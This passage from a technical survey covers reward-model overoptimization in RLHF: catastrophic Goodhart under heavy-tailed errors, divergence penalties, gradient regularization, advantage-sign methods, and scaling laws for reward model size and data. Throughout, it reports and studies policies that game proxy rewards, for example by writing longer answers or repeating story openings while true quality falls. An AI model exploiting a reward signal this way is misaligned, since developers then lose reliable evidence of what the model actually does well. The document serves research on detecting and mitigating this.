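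Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, in the normal case, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring responses shrinks toward zero even as the true reward keeps rising. A developer who checked only those responses could wrongly conclude that optimization had stopped working.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, for example as a power law such as 1/x³.

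The shape of the error distribution affects whether a high proxy reward indicates a good response. A response with a proxy reward of 10 could have a true reward of 5 and an error of 5, or a true reward of 0 and an error of 10. If the true reward and the error are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the first is about 70 billion times likelier. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the second is about 17,000 times likelier. In that case, extreme scores come almost entirely from single large errors, and the responses that get them are of ordinary quality.

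*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It lies on the border between graceful and perverse failure, because the policy loses all its gains but ends no worse than it started.

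A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a policy changes so that a share 1/t of its responses has an error above t. This adds at least one point to the average proxy reward, at the following cost in KL:

| Error threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL in nats, power-law errors (1/x³) | KL in nats, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

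Using rarer exploits to raise the average proxy reward by a given amount takes more KL divergence if errors are normal, but less if they are heavy-tailed. This is because the KL divergence is roughly the new share of those responses times the logarithm of how much likelier they have become, and under heavy tails that logarithm grows more slowly than the size of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so a KL penalty can't rule them out, whatever its weight. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can't have improved it much. The result also applies to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

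The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold KL fixed, because the policy can then make its exploits more extreme by giving up quality elsewhere.

If true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best KL-penalized policy grows without bound as the developer weakens the penalty.

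To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

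### When errors depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theory predicts no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found plenty. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality. An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. True quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about responses with quality below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Responses with a proxy reward above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. Above 3 the average is only 0.34, because most of these responses are mediocre ones that received large positive noise. However high the threshold, the average never exceeds 1.

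The outcome can be much worse when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors fall on the worst responses. True reward starts at an average of 1 and can't go below 0. In one version, responses with a proxy reward above 10 have an average true reward of about 0.01. True reward falls even faster when the error's tail is made somewhat lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer if it is still heavy and the dependence remains.

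### What a regularizer would have to change

A penalty on a reward model's weights or scores can turn heavy-tailed errors into light-tailed ones only if it shrinks the largest overestimates by a larger factor than the rest. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the tail heavy. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, half that error exceeds x with probability 1/(8x³).

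Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If no score can exceed 10, an exploit that appears in one response out of a thousand adds at most about 0.01 to the average, however extreme it is. But bounds create a different problem when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards may penalize a stock-trading agent no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

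Bounding the scores doesn't help against best-of-n if their order stays the same. A regularizer helps only if it moves overrated responses below good ones in the ranking. Even then, the light-tailed example with noisy mediocre responses would remain a problem, because its errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, but they don't have a method for building them.

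### Restraining the optimizer with a divergence penalty

Developers can limit how the policy exploits the reward model instead of repairing the reward model itself. Gao and colleagues tested the usual KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's weight. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance without raising the gold reward, widening the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

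A χ² penalty fits the theory better than a KL penalty. In the last row of the table on heavy tails, the policy has a KL of 0.013 but a χ² divergence of about 1,000, so a χ² penalty would rule it out. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that such a penalty can cancel the error term that arises when the policy moves away from the starting distribution. However, too strong a penalty also keeps the policy from reaching good responses.

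Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show how quickly guarantees of this kind run out. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a known correlation r under the starting policy. With both measured in standard deviations,

true improvement ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

If the correlation is 0.7 and a policy shifts a normal distribution of proxy rewards up by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats and the bound guarantees an improvement of about 0.1. If the shift is two standard deviations, the divergence is 2 nats and the bound allows a loss of 3.6. This is a worst case, but like Goldilocks' Law it supports light optimization.

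### Gradient regularization

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the policy move far from its starting point but steers it away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. If true quality varies smoothly and two similar responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. The method penalizes the squared size of the gradient of the expected proxy reward, which favors policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. It estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, moving the parameters a little in that direction, and computing the gradient again. The penalty moves the policy toward the smooth parts of a reward model that may not be smooth overall.

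Qwen2.5 models were trained on AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results against reference answers. Without regularization, the win rates at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2%. They were 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% with gradient regularization. All of these runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty here had a benefit beyond that of early stopping alone.

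Gradient regularization helped more when the reward was easier to exploit. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Ackermann and colleagues compared a rule that checks the final answer with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularization beat the best alternative by 4 percentage points under the rule (56.2% against 52.1%) and by 17 under the judge (41.0% against 24.2%). Training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the judge without regularization reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularization it rose to 67.8%.

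The researchers also repeated the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline three times at 1.5 billion parameters, which produced reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularization led most clearly with the less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, it did slightly worse than a KL penalty whose reference point they periodically reset to the current policy.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which strictly holds for text. The method also does not protect against a reward model that is smooth but wrong, such as one that rewards length. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see the problem in their experiments.

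### Advantage-sign robustness

Many current training algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and compute each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the smallest change to the reward model's output layer that would flip the sign of each response's advantage. The size of this change, called the radius, is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's internal representation and the group's average. For example, two responses with an advantage of 0.2, at distances of 2 and 10, have radii of 0.1 and 0.02. Their method, SignCert-PO,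 multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε sets the level of caution. With ε = 0.05, the first response's advantage is halved, while the second's is multiplied by −1.5, so the update makes the second response less likely.

Ono and colleagues compared the method with Dr.GRPO, a standard group-based algorithm. Each reward model started from the same base model as its policy. The table gives win rates against human-written references, as judged by a gold model:

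| Task and base model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

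On AlpacaFarm, training with Dr.GRPO made both policies worse, while training with SignCert-PO improved them. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO made no difference. Dai and colleagues' method, which penalizes tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support, did best there, at 78.3%. But it did worse than Dr.GRPO in single runs with the two larger models on the same task.

The table suggests that SignCert-PO helps small reward models most, but the smaller reward models were also paired with smaller policies. A better test kept Pythia 1B fixed and varied the number of preference pairs used to train the reward model. SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr.GRPO was largest with the fewest pairs, 116,000, and narrowed as the number of pairs grew.

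SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a very weak penalty, the gold reward collapsed under both algorithms. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

Robust optimization can be too cautious when the reward model is already useful. The standard version trains the policy against the worst reward function close to the proxy. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) found that this reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, against 1.20 for plain PPO. Their alternative, which peaked at 1.43, compares the policy with the best one available under the same altered reward function, so it doesn't penalize the policy for losses that no policy could avoid.

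## The size of the reward model

Limiting the optimizer does not correct a reward model's mistakes. Researchers can also change the reward model itself, and its size is the easiest property to vary. They train the same kind of reward model with different numbers of parameters, optimize a policy against each one, and compare the policies' gold rewards. In most of these experiments, larger reward models held up better. The reason is less certain, because a larger model usually starts with better knowledge of language and can also fit its training data more smoothly, and either difference could explain the result.

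### Two laws of overoptimization

Later size sweeps follow an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Their proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and their gold model had 6 billion. All the models had the GPT-3 architecture. To isolate the effect of size, they trained every proxy on the same 90,000 comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, without a KL penalty. They left out two even smaller proxies because these barely beat chance at predicting the labels and did not fit the trend.

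They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and measured gold reward in standard deviations. They then looked for formulas linking gold reward to d, the square root of the KL divergence, and settled on one for each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α controls the initial rise and β how strongly the curve bends downward. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Using log(1 + d) instead would fix this, but that version was much worse at predicting what happened under further optimization.

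Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted gold reward for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" (proxy reward 0.23, gold reward 0.48). Best-of-100 picked a sentence about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and best-of-30,000 picked one about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold model scored the pothole sentence above the right answer, which shows how far its scores can be from human judgment.

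### Where gold reward peaks

The formulas determine how far it pays to optimize. For best-of-n, the slope of gold reward is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/2β, where gold reward is α²/4β

One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point α − β log d equals β, so the peak is at

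d = exp(α/β − 1), where gold reward is βd

The following table shows what happens when β halves. The values of β are made up, and α is 1 throughout.

| Method | β | KL at the peak, in nats | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which gold reward is back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.125 | 16 | 2.0 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
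| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 | 2,981 |

For best-of-n, halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence needed to reach it, which can raise the number of samples from about 150 to about 24 million. For reinforcement learning the effect is exponential, so small errors in β can greatly shift the forecast peak. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats, although it raises gold reward there by only 12%.

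Both laws also imply that the failure eventually becomes perverse for any positive β. Gold reward falls back to its starting value of 0 at four times the KL divergence where it peaks for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If the laws hold that far, a reward model with a smaller β delays perverse failure but doesn't prevent it. For best-of-n, the delay can be long enough to make the danger irrelevant. With β at 0.125, gold reward would return to 0 only after about 10^28 samples.

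### What changed with size

As the proxies grew, β fell roughly logarithmically under both methods, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by about the same amount. Larger proxies therefore peaked higher and later. For best-of-n, α also changed with size, but for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted all the proxies, so size affected the curve only through β. There, a lower β always makes the peak come later, and also raises it as long as the peak lies beyond 1 nat.

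Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as growing robustness. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional error. Since regressional error can't make gold reward fall, they attribute β mostly to extremal error. This would mean that larger proxies keep giving sensible scores further from their training data.

This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The proxy scores were not quite proportional to d, and the researchers couldn't find a formula that fitted them well. The gold model shared the proxies' architecture and was only twice as large as the largest of them, so larger proxies may do better partly because they resemble the gold model more closely, including its quirks. Later experiments with other judges help rule this out as the whole explanation.

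### More comparisons and larger policies

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold. The researchers caution that this finding contradicts some of their other internal results and may be an artifact of the setup.

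New comparisons helped far more than repeated passes over old ones. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on held-out data was 0.686, and after four passes it was 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons requires as much training as four passes over 2,000, but it lowered the loss to 0.655. Gold reward also improved substantially with the new data but not with the extra passes.

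These results raise the possibility that size matters only because it lowers the loss on held-out comparisons. If so, a small proxy trained on a lot of data should be as robust as a large one trained on less data with the same loss. Gao and colleagues compared validation loss with gold reward at best-of-1,000 across many combinations of model size and amount of data, and found what they call weak evidence for this hypothesis.

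The size of the policy had a smaller effect. Against a 12-million-parameter proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. Results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy were similar. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. One explanation they suggest is that reinforcement learning only reweights what the starting policy already does, and a larger policy is mainly a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from.

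*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out in its review that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. It also cites work in other settings where more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. When the policy learns directly from the comparisons, the same model serves as both policy and reward model, so the two grow together. The review reports that in this setup a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

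### The square-root-logarithm law

Gao and colleagues found that α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for the amount of data. In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and any given response is a candidate answer to a prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats. Measured in standard deviations of gold reward, the average improvement is then at most

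√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits in the bound follow from the fact that the best of N normal draws lies, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Moving K nats is comparable to choosing the best of about e^K responses, so the first limit is √(2K). The second limit comes from the comparisons, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidate answers to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so even reading the labels perfectly can only identify the best of these candidates.

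Suppose p is one in a thousand. The data limit is then 3.2 standard deviations with 90,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 900,000, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only about 20%. Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the improvement is within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and the amount of data are large.

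They recommend increasing K at the same rate as log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger K risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives K's rate of growth but not its starting value. With ten times as many comparisons, K can increase by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model was from the Llama family and the proxies were from the Qwen3 family, so the gold model and proxies had less in common than those of Gao and colleagues. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers varied n up to 8,192 in best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried exponential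 tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which reweights the sampled responses so that a response's weight grows exponentially with its proxy reward.

The researchers fitted several curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks. With best-of-n and noiseless labels, f(M) = √(log M) gave R² values of 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 for the three proxies in order of size, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the smallest proxy, √M gave only 0.803 and M only 0.571. Exponential tilting gave almost the same results. The fits remained good when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

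The evidence for the exact form is weaker than these numbers suggest. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) and log M follow nearly the same curve, but statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The law held even though the gold rewards were not quite normal in the four prompts the researchers inspected.

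An R² measures the shape of each curve, so it doesn't show which size of proxy reached the highest gold reward. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters, and it applies however the developer uses the comparisons. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result that, with the same 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies peaked later. One way to reconcile them is through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. A larger reward model may carry more over. The assumption of independent rewards prevents a deeper treatment of this, because under it a comparison gives no information about a response outside the data. Real reward models do learn about such responses, since the proxies in this experiment could not otherwise have improved results on new prompts.

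### Later size sweeps

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round of training consisted of collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The larger reward models led to higher gold reward throughout.

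Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning predicts a benefit from such repeated rounds. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k with a fresh reward model, the gold rewards add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single round would give. The benefit is proportional to β, so it should be largest for the least robust reward models. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances simply add up. Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern of diminishing returns, with little improvement after the third round. In the first round, gold reward fell to negative values beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even there if each round restarted from the original policy. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons lead to higher gold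 reward.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how Nvidia trained a series of reasoning models, compares much larger reward models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one on 82,000 comparisons in a single pass, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers to difficult user requests, with an optional correction for style. With the correction, the policy trained against the largest reward model did best. It was also about 3% more accurate on a set of competition math problems than the policy trained against the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%. The smallest reward model let the policy gain reward by writing longer answers.

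Size also affected how long training could continue. In early runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy before training collapsed came after 350 steps. Averaging the loss over whole responses and squashing the reward scores into a fixed range extended this to 950 steps. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without those changes or a KL penalty. The two sets of runs used different policies, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the results on a separate benchmark broadly agree with those Gao and colleagues got using their gold model, which makes it less likely that size helps only by making the proxy resemble the gold model.

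Larger reward models do not always do better. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They used PPO and GRPO, a group-based algorithm, with 4 or 16 responses per prompt. The table shows the policy's average scores on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Its average before this training was 50.7.

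| Training method | 9-billion-parameter reward model | 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model was better in every row of the table, but by at most 1.6 points. The smaller one was clearly better on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted noise in the human preferences, which is the classic reason to prefer a simpler model. The benchmarks in the table mostly have right and wrong answers, and the reward models had also trained on correctness labels. Size may therefore help most when the labels are reliable, but one comparison of two models can't establish this.

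Hou and colleagues also extended the policy comparison to larger models. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger policies gain less.

Generative judges show a similar benefit from size, for text in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and for images and video in *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

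Differences between families of reward models can outweigh differences in size. The benchmark in *HARVE* (2026) pairs good responses with responses designed to exploit reward models. Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. In most categories, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. The researchers didn't optimize a policy against these models, which also differed in their starting models and training data. The result therefore doesn't contradict the controlled sweeps, but it shows that developers can't rely on parameter count to choose between existing reward models.

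### Better features or a smoother fit

Size may help because larger language models know more before they see any comparisons. A model that already distinguishes a correct proof from a confident mistake needs few examples to learn that people prefer the proof. A weaker model may not represent that difference, so it learns whatever visible property goes with the preferred answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports something similar, finding that smaller reward models paid more attention to style and larger ones to overall quality.

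They also test two reward models that have 14 billion parameters each and learned from the same comparisons, but started from different models. The one built on Qwen2.5 scored 93.2% on RewardBench, which tests accuracy on pairs of responses. The one built on the reasoning model Qwen3 scored 91.7%, slightly below the Qwen2.5 reward model with only 7 billion parameters. What a model learned before reward training can thus matter more than doubling its size, at least for accuracy. This explanation also fits Gao and colleagues' weak evidence about validation loss, since better features would both lower the loss and make the proxy more robust.

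Another explanation is that a larger network can fit the same labels with a smoother function. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a smooth function has a small one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth fitting takes many parameters. Suppose a network with P parameters learns from N noisy examples, each a point in D dimensions. If its average squared error on those examples is below the noise variance σ² by an amount ε, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

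Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(ND/P)

Fitting N labels in some way takes only about N parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about N × D.

The proof counts functions. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. In a high-dimensional space, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't output +1 on a large share of them and −1 on another large share. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the chance that it fits all N examples is at most about exp(−ND/L²). A network with P parameters can represent roughly e^P noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about ND/L², which means L must be at least about √(ND/P).

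If this is why size helps, the two kinds of simplicity conflict, because a reward model with fewer parameters is less smooth. A small network that fits all its labels has to change its score abruptly somewhere, and an optimizer can search for such places. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a small network to copy a large one can improve the trade-off between size and smoothness by only a logarithmic factor, unless the large network is exponentially large.

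But the law's assumptions don't match most reward models well. It applies only to a network that fits its training labels to an error below the noise level. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data, which limits such fitting, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping once the error reaches the noise level could remove the need for a large network. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment contained no random noise, so the law doesn't directly explain their results. It is more relevant to reward models trained on human labels, which are noisy, and to those trained for several passes.

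Even where the law applies, reward models may already have more parameters than it requires. With 90,000 examples and an effective dimension of 100, a smooth fit would take about 9 million parameters, ignoring constants, but Gao and colleagues' proxies kept improving up to 3 billion. With an effective dimension of 10,000, it would take 900 million, more than most of their proxies had. Nobody knows the effective dimension of text. Bubeck and Sellke face the same difficulty with images, and call their own estimate for real datasets highly speculative. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they put the requirement at 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments they cite, resistance to small changes in the image improved sharply at around 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million.

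Later work has relaxed the original assumption that the data have roughly normal tails. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same bound for some distributions with heavier, exponential tails, under an extra condition on the network's capacity. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound of √(N/P), without the factor for dimension. It also shows that when the number of examples is more than exponential in the dimension, no network of any size can fit them all smoothly.

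The law rules out a smooth fit when a model has too few parameters, but it doesn't guarantee one when the model has many. A smooth function can also be wrong in the way that a reward for length is, a mistake that better features could correct but extra smoothness would not. This makes the features explanation the better supported of the two for now, although most of its direct evidence concerns accuracy. A stronger test would hold the number of parameters fixed, vary the quality of the starting model, and measure both the smoothness of each reward model and the gold reward after optimization.

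## Accuracy on held-out comparisons and value in training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons where it prefers the same response as the labelers. Choosing this way makes sense only if a more accurate reward model also trains a better policy. In the scalar size sweeps, larger reward models were usually both more accurate and better for training, so those experiments can't separate the two qualities. In theory, a low test error guarantees little once optimization changes which errors matter. Several recent experiments measured accuracy and training results separately and found that they often diverged.

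### Generative judges in creative writing

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and generates a verdict on which response is better, either directly or after reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared these two formats as training signals in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026. The task was writing short stories, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family.

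The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and gave only verdicts. It learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story marked as better, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 more pairs for training proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the gold verdicts through supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO. They wrote eight judgments of each pair, and GRPO reinforced those that reached the gold verdict.

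The researchers then used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the update makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The researchers regularly sampled stories from each policy, had the gold judge compare them, and converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

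Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on the fixed test pairs at every size. But in training, the answer-only judge's policy usually reached a higher peak gold rating. The table shows the size of its lead.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
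| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, but only five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they come from resampling the gold judge's comparisons and each policy was trained only once.

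In a separate set of ratings, which also covered judges without fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with an answer-only judge of the same size peaked at a gold rating of 961, and the one trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803. The policy with the reasoning judge then overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

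Training with larger answer-only judges kept improving the policy, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy's peak rating rose from 1,488 with a judge of its own size to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the policy reached 1,507 with 8 billion parameters but 1,451 with 14 billion.

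The researchers also trained policies against earlier versions of a single reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy was 79.2% after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training against the 250-step version produced the better policy. The two versions had the same format, size and training method, so none of these can explain the difference.

Raychev and colleagues point out that judges with the same error rate can do different amounts of damage. Let Δ be how much the policy's preference for the better story over the worse one, measured in log-probability, has grown since training began. In DPO, a wrong verdict changes the gradient of the loss by β∇Δ, where β is a constant. This change is close to zero when the two stories are nearly identical, so the error hardly matters, but the same error can move the policy a long way when the stories are very different. Accuracy counts both errors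 equally, and it is measured on stories the policy didn't write. The researchers did not test whether this explains their results.

### Why this doesn't favor simpler judges

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the results don't show that judges should be simpler. Without fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a higher peak than the answer-only one, 542 against 476. The answer-only judges were simpler only in that they wrote less. They had as many parameters as the reasoning judges, and adding parameters made them better.

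Another problem is that the gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so answer-only proxies may have done well partly by sharing its quirks. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize repetition across a collection.

In a follow-up, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from each format. It chose the answer-only policy in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and in 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The combined result, 42 of 80, is inconclusive (95% interval 42% to 63%). The rating gaps in the table imply that answer-only would have won about 69% and 82% of these comparisons, respectively, if this model judged stories as the gold judge does.

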